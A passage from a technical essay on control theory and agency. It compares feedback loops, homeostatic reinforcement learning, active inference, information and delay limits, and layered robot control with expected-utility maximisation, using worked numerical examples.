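This is at least 1 at every frequency exactly when k² − 2k is not negative, which for a stable loop means a gain of 2 or more. Kalman proved that, in general, a stable control law is optimal if and only if its return difference has a size of at least 1 at all frequencies. He saw this as a link between optimal control and the older view that feedback is meant to reduce the effect of variations in a system's components. In the example, a constant push d leaves the system resting at d/(k − 1), which is d/2 with a gain of 3 and 2d with a gain of 1.5.

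The theorem assumes that the system is linear and has a single input, and that the controller senses every state variable without delay. Fujii and Narazaki (1984) showed that with several inputs, an optimal law must also satisfy a geometric condition. When there are several state variables, different cost functions can have the same optimal law, so an observer who knows the law perfectly may still not know the cost function.

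Even when the cost is unique, the controller need not use it in any calculation, just as a thermostat doesn't. But the maximising description predicts how the gain should change if the system changes. Suppose an observer measures a gain of 3, infers that q = 3, and then makes the system less stable, so that dx/dt = 2x + u. The optimal gain for the same cost is now 2 + √7, or about 4.6. An agent that re-optimises will move to the new gain, whereas a fixed loop will stay at 3, which is still enough to stabilise the system. A loop with a second mechanism that retunes its gain might also reach 4.6, and the observer would then have to find out how it reached that gain.

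### Reward as a fall in drive

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proves a similar equivalence for hunger, thirst and body temperature. In the model, an animal's internal state consists of several variables, each with a set point. The drive is the distance between the current state and the set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive, so food is rewarding to a hungry animal and unpleasant to one that is overfull. The animal learns to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1.

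Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. The discounted sum of rewards is then

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …
= D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Because the animal can't change D₀ and 1 − γ is positive, maximising reward is the same as minimising the discounted sum of deviations from the set points. Suppose the drive starts at 10 and γ is 0.9. An animal that reduces it to 4 and then to 0 receives 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6, while one that lets it rise to 15 before reducing it to 0 receives −5 + 0.9 × 15 = 8.5. Without discounting, both would receive 10, because the reward lost when the drive rises is fully regained when it falls.

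Keramati and Gutkin's conclusion that animals need to discount the future to stay healthy depends on their definition of reward. If each step's reward were −D, an animal that didn't discount would still have a reason to avoid the detour. They also extend their conclusion to other forms of discounting, such as hyperbolic discounting. However, the exact equivalence holds only for exponential discounting. With other forms, rearranging the sum in the same way still gives a weighted sum of deviations, but the weights no longer match the discount applied to rewards.

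The two objectives are equivalent, but that doesn't mean every feedback loop achieves them. A loop that responds only to its current error will often do worse than an animal that learns. In one experiment, researchers gave rats a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves at the cue, before there was any error to correct. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned to do the same, because warming up in advance reduced the total deviation over the day.

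Their account of overeating shows how hard it can be to tell a utility from a set point. They add a bonus, T, to the reward for very tasty food, regardless of how much the food reduces the drive. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point and each portion adds K to the internal state, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), or as a faulty sensor that reads the internal state too low by that amount. An experimenter who offered only one portion size couldn't tell these explanations apart. If the portion size varied while the bonus stayed the same, the apparent set point would fall as the portions got bigger, whereas a set point that had really risen would be the same for every portion size.

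*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the same definition of reward to the appetite for salt. But Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated variable, and they leave the rewards of company and novelty as open problems. Their definition of drive also assumes that hunger and cold share a single scale, whereas theories of "coalitional agency", in which an agent's parts have their own goals, do not take this for granted.

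### Preferences as probabilities

Keramati and Gutkin propose that the drive D(H) can also be read as −ln p(H), where p(H) is the probability of finding a healthy organism in state H. Information theorists call this quantity the surprise of the state, so the set point is the least surprising state. Active inference, developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is a whole theory of action based on this idea. In this theory, an agent acts to make its observations match its predictions, and its goals are fixed predictions, such as that it will be warm.

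If the logarithms of an agent's preferred probabilities for states are treated as utilities, their expected value is an expected utility. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, start with a reward R for each state and give the state a preferred probability proportional to exp(βR), where β measures how strongly the agent prefers states with higher reward. The logarithm of this probability is βR plus a constant, so it represents the same preferences as R.

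But active inference agents don't simply maximise the expected log-probability. When they can observe the state directly, they minimise the mismatch (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the outcomes they predict and the outcomes they prefer. This mismatch equals the expected surprise minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are. Suppose an agent's preferred distribution gives 50% to a room at 20 degrees, 35% to 18 and 15% to 16. The utilities are the logs of these probabilities: −0.69, −1.05 and −1.90. The agent can have 18 degrees for certain or use a faulty heater that is equally likely to produce 20 or 16. The heater's expected utility is −1.30, so an expected-utility maximiser chooses the certain 18 degrees. The active inference agent subtracts the heater's entropy, 0.69, from its expected surprise, 1.30. The heater's mismatch is therefore 0.60,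 compared with 1.05 for the certain option, so the agent chooses the heater.

Multiplying the utilities by a β of 3 would reverse this choice, because the entropy term stays the same size. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues prove that the agent's plans are sure to maximise expected reward in the limit as β goes to infinity, where entropy only breaks ties. Even in this limit, their guarantee of an optimal policy covers the standard version of active inference only when it plans one step ahead. This version scores an action by adding up all the sequences that start with it, including those the agent would abandon once it saw where it was. A newer, recursive version works backwards from the last step and so matches the standard method of optimal control over any finite number of steps.

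When the agent can't observe the state directly, its objective has an information-seeking term. In the most common form, the agent maximises

(expected log-probability of its observations under its preferences) + (expected information gain)

where the information gain is the amount by which observations will change its beliefs. An agent that didn't care what was in a box would still open it.

Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, argue that this gives active inference an advantage over maximising reward. They simulate a maze with two upper arms. One pays $1,000 for each time step spent there, and the other costs $1,000. A cue in the bottom arm shows which is which. The agent starts in the middle and has two moves. Their active inference agent reads the cue and then collects $1,000. For their reward maximiser, every first move has an expected reward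 of zero, so it picks one at random.

This reward maximiser plans only one move ahead, whereas expected-utility theory applies to whole policies. Reading the cue first earns $1,000 for certain. Trying an upper arm first earns $2,000 or nothing with equal probability, because either result reveals where to go next. Waiting in the middle first earns nothing on average. A maximiser that plans both moves will never wait, and it will strictly prefer the cue if it values a second $1,000 even slightly less than the first.

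Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, makes the point in general. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent gets only partial information about the state.) The best policy for expected reward already seeks out information whenever it will lead to better choices later. The standard active inference agent needs a bonus for information because it plans as though it will never update its beliefs along the way, a mistake the bonus partly makes up for. Wei derives upper bounds on how much reward such an agent can lose relative to the best policy, and the bound is smaller with the bonus than without it. This result requires strong assumptions, including that each step brings a substantial amount of information, and a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the loss itself is smaller.

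The recursive version does plan to update its beliefs, so its expected reward already includes the value of information, and adding the bonus counts that value twice. Wei warns that the agent may then be distracted into learning things that don't help it. Making the preferences stronger relative to the bonus reduces the problem, and in the limit the agent is an ordinary maximiser of expected reward.

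Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues also claim that active inference is universal: any reinforcement learner that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences. One assumption is that a detailed enough description of the environment fully determines what the agent does. They then interpret the probabilities of what will happen to the agent and its surroundings, given its history, as the agent's preferences. This comes close to the trivial utility function, because if a system's preferences are whatever tends to happen around it, we learn nothing by finding that it acts on them.

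### The good regulator theorem

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, object that such a description may belong to the observer and not to the system. An observer can interpret even a simple feedback device mathematically as performing Bayesian inference, although nothing inside it represents a probability. They make the same objection to the good regulator theorem, from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*.

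Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than the title of their paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system so as to make the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. Its responses are therefore a function of the system's states, which is all they meant by a model. The thermostat is nearly a model of the weather in this sense. Its heater output is o = G(r − d)/(1 + G), so anyone who knows the dial setting r and the gain G can calculate the outdoor temperature d from the output. But the thermostat has no outdoor sensor and makes no separate use of this information.

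The usual counterexamples are Braitenberg vehicles, small carts whose light sensors drive their wheels directly. If each sensor drives the opposite wheel, a light on the left speeds up the right wheel and the cart turns towards the light. The cart appears to seek the light, though it has only two wires connecting its sensors to its wheels, and no map or stored belief about where the light is.

Recent repairs of the theorem use an "interpretation map", which assigns a belief about the environment to each internal state of a device. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the internal state, the assigned belief changes as Bayes' rule requires. According to Horibe and Suzuki, this work shows that being able to regulate something is mathematically equivalent to having a model in this sense, even for Braitenberg vehicles. The repaired theorem holds because "model" is now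 defined broadly enough to include the counterexamples, so the theorem can't be evidence that a good regulator predicts or plans in the way that a self-driving car does. Horibe and Suzuki add that these results assume a successful regulator and don't explain how one arises.

They themselves propose looking for variables that a system generates and that then constrain its parts. One of their examples is the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which shuts down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, before the oxygen runs out. In its natural surroundings, warmth usually comes before a lack of oxygen. When experimenters reverse this correlation, the bacteria can evolve a weaker link between temperature and respiration. The link is therefore part of the bacterium's organisation, and biologists can alter it and measure the effect. Even so, it could be a simple switch tuned by natural selection,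 with no utilities or probabilities inside the cell.

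## Limits that delay, bandwidth and computation set on any agent

Control theorists and computer scientists have proved limits on what any agent can achieve when its signals arrive late or carry few bits, or when it has too little time to compute. An observer's choice of allowed utility functions partly determines whether a thermostat counts as a maximiser, but it doesn't change how closely the thermostat can hold a temperature when its signals are slow or coarse. The limits apply to planners and feedback loops alike, so they don't directly favour either model of agency. They rule out some mechanisms and help to explain when several loops do better than one.

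### How many bits it takes to keep something steady

Suppose a system's deviation from its target triples at every step unless corrected, and a sensor can send the controller one bit per step. At the start, the controller has only an interval of width 1 in which the deviation must lie. The first bit can halve this interval to 0.5, but by the next step it has tripled to 1.5. The controller can correct for its best estimate of the deviation, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty, which grows by half at every step. With two bits per step, the controller can narrow the interval to a quarter, which triples to 0.75, so the uncertainty shrinks.

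In general, a system that multiplies its errors by a at each step also multiplies the uncertainty by |a|, while R bits can divide it by at most 2^R. No controller can stabilise the system unless

2^R > |a|

Engineers call this the data-rate theorem. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) reviews earlier work showing that the critical rate for a linear system with several variables depends only on the product of the unstable growth factors. If one part of the system doubles its errors at each step and another triples them, the controller needs more than log₂ 6 bits per step, or about 2.6. Parts that settle without control do not add to the required rate. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) reports that unknown disturbances and slow communication can only raise it.

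Holding a linear system at a point, keeping it within a region and stabilising it from any starting position all lead to the same formula. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that these are fundamentally different problems for nonlinear systems.

The theorem applies to any agent whose goals require keeping something unstable under control, such as its own balance. This is true regardless of how the controller turns bits into actions or what the agent ultimately values.

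### What delay adds

The data-rate condition determines whether control is possible at all, but not how good it can be. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, give an exact answer for a simple system. At each step, the deviation x is multiplied by a, and then a disturbance of size at most 1 and the controller's correction are added to it. The correction passes through a channel that rounds it to one of 2^R values and delivers it late. Let T be the net delay, which is the number of steps by which the correction lags behind the disturbance, after subtracting any advance warning. If 2^R > |a|, the smallest worst-case deviation that any controller can guarantee is

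(1 + |a| + |a|² + … + |a|^(T−1)) + |a|^T / (2^R − |a|)  when T > 0

1 / (2^R − |a|)  when T ≤ 0

The bracket in the first line is the error due to delay. For T steps, disturbances accumulate and grow before any correction can reach them. The remaining term is the error due to rounding (quantisation). Suppose first that there is no delay, and let e be the largest error that rounding leaves. One step later this has grown to |a|e, and a new disturbance may have added 1, so the next correction must cover everything from −(|a|e + 1) to |a|e + 1. With 2^R evenly spaced corrections, the remaining error is at most (|a|e + 1)/2^R. Setting this equal to e gives e = 1/(2^R − |a|). With a delay, each disturbance grows by a factor of |a|^T before its correction arrives, so the remaining error is larger by the same factor.

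Suppose deviations double at each step (a = 2), the controller receives 2 bits per step (R = 2) and the delay is 3 steps (T = 3). The delay then adds 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 to the worst-case error and rounding adds 8/2 = 4, for a total of 11. Unlimited bandwidth would remove the rounding error, leaving a total of 7. With R still at 2, doubling the delay to 6 steps raises the total to 95.

This test is generous to the controller, which sees the state and the disturbances exactly, remembers everything and can use any rule. A perfect expected-utility maximiser with the same channel could not guarantee a smaller deviation. Only advance warning of disturbances removes the delay term. Doyle and Csete observe in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*, a paper on brains and engineering, that delay would do little harm in a world without uncertainty, because an agent could carry out a fixed sequence of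 actions, but that no such world exists in practice.

### Fast loops and accurate loops

Speed and accuracy compete for the same resources. A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick fibres, which are fast, or many thin ones, which are slow but carry more information. Matni and colleagues represent this as R = λT, where T is the signalling delay and λ measures how much nerve is available. With a = 1 and λ = 0.1, the worst-case error of a single loop is

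T + 1/(2^(0.1T) − 1)

| Delay T | Delay term | Rounding term | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13.9 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

The best loop is neither the fastest nor the most accurate. (These totals, and the ones that follow, are arithmetic on the paper's formula and not measurements. At T = 4, the channel would have 2^0.4 or about 1.3 levels, which no real channel can have.)

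A second disturbance might be ten times larger but visible well in advance. A cyclist, for example, feels bumps in the ground without warning but sees the bends of the trail ahead. The warning removes the delay term, so the second disturbance adds 10/(2^R − 1) to the error. At the fast loop's bit rate, R = 0.4, this is about 31. A separate slow loop with 30 steps of warning can tolerate a delay of 30 steps, which allows R = 3 and reduces the added error to 10/7, or about 1.4. The two loops together have a worst-case error of about 8.6.

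If a single loop handles both disturbances through one channel, the same reasoning gives an error of T + 11/(2^(0.1T) − 1). The lowest error is about 20.5, at a compromise delay of about 12 steps. The two-loop design has twice as much nerve, but giving the single loop the same amount (λ = 0.2) only lowers its error to about 13.4. The two-loop design keeps its advantage even if each channel must carry a whole number of bits. The best fast loop then has T = 10 and R = 1, for an error of 11. A second loop at the same rate would add 10, while the slow loop would still add 1.4.

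A second loop helps because the two jobs differ. If the foreseeable disturbance were a tenth the size of the unforeseeable one, adding a second loop would reduce the error only from 7.4 to 7.1. Matni and colleagues compare this to travel, where combining walking, buses and planes makes sense for a long journey but not for a visit to the next block. They also relate the model to the fibres of the optic nerve and to experiments with a cycling game.

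The model supports having loops of different speeds, but it doesn't quite amount to layered control, because neither of its two loops sets the other's reference. They run in parallel, and their outputs add up. The model also assumes that the bumps and bends reach the right loops already separated, whereas a real agent would have to tell them apart.

### The cost of computing the best policy

An agent with perfect signals would still have to work out what to do. Dynamic programming, the standard exact method, works backwards from the last step and calculates, for every possible state, the best total that the agent can achieve from there. The agent then needs to look only one step ahead, rather than compare whole policies one by one.

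The number of states limits what an agent can compute. In an example from Matni and colleagues, the top layer of a small wheeled robot divides the floor into 14 × 14 = 196 squares. Adding 14 possible headings would make 2,744 cells. A robot with 18 joints has 36 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. Even a very coarse division of each variable into ten levels makes 10³⁶ cells. A computer that updated 10¹⁸ cells per second would need about 32 billion years to update them all once, more than twice the age of the universe.

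Some problems have a structure that makes a grid unnecessary. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, like those in Kalman's theorem, an engineer can calculate the exact optimal policy with matrix algebra. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables, so 36 variables are easy to handle. Approximate methods can also work very well on problems where a grid is impractical. The figure of 10³⁶ is therefore evidence against exact optimisation by brute force, but not against planning in general.

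Planning gets much harder when the agent can't observe the whole state, because the best action then depends on everything it has observed so far. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning a limited number of steps ahead under partial observation is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists think such problems take exponential time in the worst case, although nobody has proved it. With no limit on the number of steps, whether any policy reaches a given level of expected reward is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. These are worst-case results, and many particular problems are manageable, but an agent can't in general follow the rule "choose the policy with the highest expected utility".

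### Putting a price on information

One response is to include the cost of deciding in the decision. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) start with an agent's habits, described by a probability p₀(x) for each option x before it deliberates. Deliberation changes these probabilities at a cost. They assume that the cost of making an event certain depends only on its probability p, is higher for less likely events, and adds up over successive steps. Because the probabilities of successive steps multiply, the cost must be proportional to −log p. They compare this to squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box, which takes work proportional to the same quantity.

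The agent then maximises its expected utility minus the price of the information, where the amount of information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its new probabilities and its habits, and each unit costs 1/β. The solution is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(β × U(x))

For example, a commuter might normally drive on 80% of days and take the train on 20%. Today the train is better by one unit of utility. If β is 0, the commuter cannot deliberate, and the chance of taking the train stays at 20%. It rises to 40% when β is 1, 83% when β is 3 and 99.98% when β is 10. As β goes to infinity, the commuter becomes an ordinary maximiser.

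At β = 3, the commuter gets an expected utility of 0.83, minus 0.31 for information, which leaves 0.52. Making certain of the train would give a utility of 1, but the deduction would rise to 0.54, leaving 0.46. Following habit involves no deduction and gives 0.20. The best policy after the deduction for information is therefore one that sometimes takes the worse option.

This measure doesn't capture all the computation a decision requires. If two buttons are equally likely to be the right one, choosing correctly takes one bit, even if finding the right one requires factoring a 600-digit number. The formula is better suited to agents that search by trying out options at random. Ortega and Braun leave for future work the question of how it relates to the time and memory that algorithms need.

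Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, extend the rule to an agent that faces many situations. The best habits are now the agent's average behaviour across all of them, and the penalty for processing information depends on how closely its actions follow the situation. They point out that a system cannot implement a maximiser that needs more information than the system's channel can carry. An agent with this limit has to treat some situations alike.

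In one of their examples, a shop's software sees what a customer has bought and recommends another product. Recommending the ideal product for each purchase, such as a laptop sleeve for a laptop, is worth 3 units of utility. Recommending the bestseller in the right category (computers, small appliances, fruit or baking) is worth 2.2, and recommending the bestseller in the right half of the shop (electrical goods or food) is worth 1.6. If the 13 possible purchases are equally likely, these three policies need about 3.7, 2.0 and 1.0 bits of information about the purchase. If 0.3 units of utility are deducted per bit, recommending the ideal product is the best of the three, with a net value of 1.9. At 0.5 per bit, the category bestseller is narrowly the best, with 1.2. At 0.7 per bit, the bestseller from the right half of the shop is the best, with 0.9. The fully optimal policy mixes these levels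 and changes gradually with the deduction. A larger deduction favours more abstract categories because they require fewer bits.

Genewein and colleagues then add a second level of decision-making. In the shop, one stage could identify the category, which takes 2 bits, and a second could choose the product within it, which takes 1.7. Two processors that can each handle 2 bits could then make the ideal recommendation together, which neither could do alone. *An Information-theoretic On-line Learning Principle for Specialization in Hierarchical Decision-Making Systems* (2019) generalises this point to groups of limited decision-makers with a rule that selects among them. *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints* (2017) derives something similar for planning over time. Penalising information processing produces coarser and finer versions of the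 same map, and the planner uses the level of detail that its computational limits allow.

The levels in these hierarchies differ in detail, but they needn't be feedback loops or run at different speeds. The hierarchies also come from an expected-utility calculation with an added penalty, so supporters of expected utility can cite them as support as easily as supporters of layered control can.

### Optimal for a slightly wrong model

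A policy that is optimal for a model may perform very badly in a world that differs slightly from it. The classic example is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, which combines a filter that estimates the state of a linear system from noisy measurements with a feedback law that acts on the estimate. The regulator minimises the average quadratic cost if the model is right.

Without the filter, optimal control tolerates large errors in the assumed strength of the actuator. When the controller senses every state variable directly, the loop remains stable if the actuator is at least half as strong as expected, with no upper limit, according to Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides in *Control System Design*. For example, the system dx/dt = x + u with a gain of 3 remains stable until the actuator has lost two thirds of its strength.

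Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked what margins remain once the controller has to rely on a filter. The whole abstract reads "There are none." His counterexample has two variables, both unstable. The controller can push only the second and measure only the first. Let m be the actuator's true strength divided by the strength that the filter assumes, q the weight on deviation in the cost, and σ the intensity of the random disturbances. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), the system can be stable only if

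1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

When q and σ are both 60, f and d are both 10, and the system is stable only if m lies between 0.92 and 1.01. An actuator just over 1% stronger than expected therefore makes it unstable. Increasing q and σ can bring the upper limit arbitrarily close to 1. The filter uses the assumed actuator strength to predict the effect of each push, so an actuator stronger than assumed causes errors in the estimate, which the controller then acts on.

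Not all optimal controllers are fragile. *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1983) extended the wide robustness margins to many nonlinear and noisy systems, provided that the controller can measure the whole state. Bernhardsson and Åström note that engineers used LQG for the space programme and aircraft, where good models were often available. Doyle himself suggested reducing the fragility by designing the filter as though there were extra noise. This makes the filter worse by its own measure of error but may make the whole system safer.

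Doyle and Csete describe the more systematic response, robust control, which optimises the worst case rather than the average over a range of disturbances and modelling errors. In the lecture slides for *Universal laws and architecture 4*, Doyle states the underlying view that uncertainty is "more in models than in probabilities".

A defender of expected utility can attribute the failure in the counterexample to overconfident beliefs rather than to maximising. The LQG regulator is certain that the actuator has exactly the assumed strength. A maximiser that gave some probability to a strength of 1.02 would account for the risk of the system running away and choose a different policy. This answer seems right, but it requires the agent to have thought of the possible error, and planning over many models at once is computationally hard.

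Whether robust control itself departs from expected utility depends on how cautious it is. Ortega and Braun show that average-case and worst-case control are limits of a single formula, in which the value of a gamble is

V = (1/β) × log(Σ p₀(x) × exp(β × U(x)))

and β now describes the agent's attitude to its environment. Suppose a gamble gives a utility of 10 with a probability of 90% and otherwise 0. As β approaches 0, V approaches the expected utility, 9. When β is −1, V is only 2.3, so the agent would rather have a certain 5. Yet it is still an expected-utility maximiser, because ranking gambles by V is the same as ranking them by the expected value of −exp(−U), a more cautious utility function. As β goes to minus infinity, V falls to 0, the worst outcome. Here the agent really does violate an axiom. It prefers a certain 5 to any gamble with the slightest chance of 0, so it breaks continuity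 in the same way as the person who won't take any risk of death for a second candy bar. Engineers avoid the absurd consequences by limiting which errors count, for example to actuators within 20% of the expected strength. Choosing that range does some of the work that probabilities do in the expected-utility model.

### Limits as constraints on a maximiser

Supporters of expected utility often reply that such limits don't undermine the theory, because a limit on bits, time or computing power reduces the number of policies available to an agent, and a rational agent picks the best of those that remain. Most of the results support this reply, because they favour layers for scoring well and so can't also be arguments against scoring. Matni and colleagues obtained their formula by minimising a cost function over every possible controller. The two-loop design is better because it has a lower worst-case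 error, which is a single number. Hierarchies emerge in Genewein and colleagues' model because they maximise utility minus cost.

As a description of mechanism, the reply is much weaker. Finding the best policy within the limits is an optimisation problem too, and usually a harder one than the original. An agent that tried to solve it would need computing power to decide how to use its computing power, and so on without end. Ortega and Braun escape this regress by assuming that the agent can't reason about its limits at all. It tries options at random until its resources run out, and keeps the best one it has found. In one of their examples, the agent draws numbers from 1 to 10 and pays 0.02 per draw, and the best time to stop is after about 35 draws. The agent itself doesn't work this out. The formula is an as-if model of its choices, and if they are in fact optimal, that is because evolution,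 training or an engineer set the stopping point. (Judging an agent's whole program in this way, instead of its separate choices, is the idea behind the standard called bounded optimality.)

The reply also becomes as empty as the trivial utility function if a theorist can add any limit after seeing the behaviour. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the limits separately. Physiologists can measure how long a nerve takes to carry a signal and how many fibres it contains, and the formula for delay and rounding then gives a prediction that could be false. The commuter's β is harder to measure. A researcher would have to estimate it from the commuter's choices, but could then check whether it falls by a predictable amount when the commuter has less time to decide.

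## How one global optimisation problem becomes a stack of controllers

When engineers can't solve an optimisation problem as a whole, they can still formulate it and then split it into parts that feedback loops can handle. Sometimes the loops together reach the same solution a global optimiser would find. More often they reach a workable solution, but how far it is from the optimum is unknown.

### Sharing a link without a planner

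Suppose two computers send data over a link that can carry 10 units per second. Sending at a rate x is worth log x to the first computer and 3·log x to the second. The global problem is to maximise

log x₁ + 3·log x₂, with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10

A central planner could solve this easily, but it would need both utility functions and the capacity in one place. Instead, the link can charge a price p per unit, while each computer picks the rate that maximises its own utility minus what it pays. For the first, log x₁ − p·x₁ is highest at x₁ = 1/p. For the second, the best rate is 3/p. After each round, the link changes its price by the rule

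new p = p + s·(x₁ + x₂ − 10)

where s is a small positive number. If the price starts at 0.5, the computers send at 2 and 6, which leaves 2 units of capacity unused. With s at 0.02, the price drops to 0.46 and total traffic rises to 8.7. The price goes on falling until it settles at 0.4, where the rates are 2.5 and 7.5.

No other split that fits on the link has a higher total utility. At a price of 0.4, neither computer could gain by changing its rate, so no other split gives a higher total of utilities minus payments. The two computers pay 4 between them, and any other split that fits would cost them at most 4, so its total utility can't be higher either.

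The link is an ordinary feedback loop with a reference of 10 and a gain of s. If s is above 0.08, the price overshoots and never settles.

*Layering as Optimization Decomposition* (Chiang, Low and colleagues, 2007) surveys work that extends this idea to whole networks, whose protocols engineers had until then mostly designed ad hoc. A shorter survey, *Layering As Optimization Decomposition* (2006), summarises the method, which treats the entire network as one utility-maximisation problem and each layer, such as routing or congestion control, as a subproblem. The layers communicate through variables that, like the price here, coordinate the subproblems. Splitting the same problem differently produces different layers.

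Prices work in the example because each extra unit of data is worth less than the one before, and they can fail when this isn't true. Suppose instead that each computer wants to make a video call, which is worth 1 at a rate of 6 or more and nothing below that, and that the link can carry only one call. The best result is for one computer to call. But any price low enough for one computer to call is low enough for both, and at any higher price neither will, so no price reliably produces that result.

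The guarantee also covers only the point where the system comes to rest. If the price starts at 0.3, the computers send 13.3 units per second, more than the link can carry, until the price rises enough. Matni and colleagues therefore call this line of work an important but incomplete first step. The limitation matters more for a robot, which can fall over before it reaches its ideal posture, than for a network, which can resend lost data.

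### Splitting a robot's task into three

Matni and colleagues begin with what they call the overall synthesis problem, which is to find a policy for the robot that meets three conditions. The robot's motion must obey the laws of physics, its position and controls must stay within safe limits, and its whole history must satisfy a specification written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing when events happen.

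Their running example is a wheeled robot on a square floor whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. The robot can roll and turn but can't slide sideways. It has to visit a circle of radius 0.1 in the centre of the floor and then the top right corner. In temporal logic this is

F(centre ∧ F corner)

where F means "at some point from now on" and ∧ means "and".

The derivation repeats one move. It adds a second copy of a variable and requires the two copies to agree, which leaves the problem's solutions unchanged. It then drops this requirement so that separate layers can work on the two copies.

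Matni and colleagues copy the robot's position first. They divide the floor into 14 × 14 squares and add a second, coarser description of the robot's journey, as a sequence of squares with moves up, down, left and right. Initially, the robot must be in the planned square at each step. Once they drop this condition, finding a suitable sequence of squares becomes a separate problem, which forms the decision layer. A search program can solve it without any information about wheels or motors, on the assumption that the robot can carry out any sequence of moves.

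Next, they add a reference path, which is another copy of the position but with exact coordinates. The path must pass through the chosen squares and stay on the floor. At first it must also match the robot's real movement, but they then drop that condition except at the starting point. The planning layer finds the path using a simplified model in which the robot is a point that can move in any direction. It plans only a limited number of steps ahead and replans from the robot's actual position as the robot moves.

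The feedback layer must then make the real robot follow the path, though no longer exactly. It minimises the tracking error, which is the distance between the robot and the path, plus a penalty for effort. In practice it is often a simple rule that corrects errors in position and speed in proportion to their size.

| Layer | What it produces | What it leaves out | How often it updates |
|---|---|---|---|
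| Decision | a sequence of squares that meets the specification | how the robot moves | rarely |
| Planning | a reference path through the squares | the robot's heading | at an intermediate rate |
| Feedback | commands to the motors | the specification and the edges of the floor | often over 1,000 times a second |

Unlike the cyclist's two parallel loops, this is layered control in the full sense, because each layer sets a reference for the one below.

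Without the conditions, the reference path may stay on the floor while the robot, which follows it imperfectly, rolls off. The planner therefore needs tighter limits than the real ones. In the example, the feedback layer can keep the robot within 0.05 of the path in each direction, so if the path stays between −0.95 and 0.95, the robot will stay between −1 and 1.

The same applies to the squares. Each is about 0.14 wide, so if the robot may stray by 0.05 on either side, the planner has a strip only 0.04 wide for the path. If the robot could stray by 0.08, no path would be certain to keep it in the right square. The decision layer would then need bigger squares, even though the floor and the task hadn't changed.

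These margins replace the price in the network example. The price made the separate answers add up to the global optimum, but a margin only makes them compatible, so the robot may take a longer route than necessary. Matni and colleagues say that splitting a problem often loses little performance, but their derivation does not bound the loss. They also cite designs that come closer to using a price, in which the planner's objective penalises paths that are hard for the feedback layer to follow.

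### How fast the lower layer has to be

A fixed margin assumes that tracking errors stay small. Matni and colleagues' first theorem covers errors that start large and shrink. Let h be the safety margin, such as the distance to a wall. An upper layer sends velocity commands which, if the robot obeyed them exactly, would never let the margin shrink faster than α·h. The robot would therefore slow down as it approached the wall. The lower layer reduces the difference between the actual and commanded velocity at a rate λ, so that an initial difference E has fallen to at most E·e^(−λt) after a time t. If h is a distance, the robot never hits the wall provided that

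λ > α and h at the start ≥ E / (λ − α)

(The full theorem has two more constants, for other kinds of margin and for errors that grow briefly before they shrink.)

Suppose α is 1 per second and a robot one metre from a wall is approaching it 2 metres per second faster than commanded. If λ is 4, the robot needs a starting margin of 0.67 metres, so it is safe. If λ is 2.5, it needs 1.33 metres, and if the error shrinks no faster than this rate, the robot hits the wall in just under a second.

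When λ is smaller than α, no starting distance is enough to keep the robot from hitting the wall. With a λ of 0.5 and an initial error of only 0.1 metres per second, it hits the wall after about 3.6 seconds. The commanded speed falls as the robot gets closer, but the error falls more slowly and eventually exceeds it.

The theorem turns the usual advice that lower layers should be faster into a condition engineers can check. As long as the lower layer is fast enough, the upper one needs no model of the robot's legs or motors, so the same commands can steer a drone and a four-legged robot. The theorem is about safety and doesn't show that the robot's route is a good one.

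### Why the layers should differ

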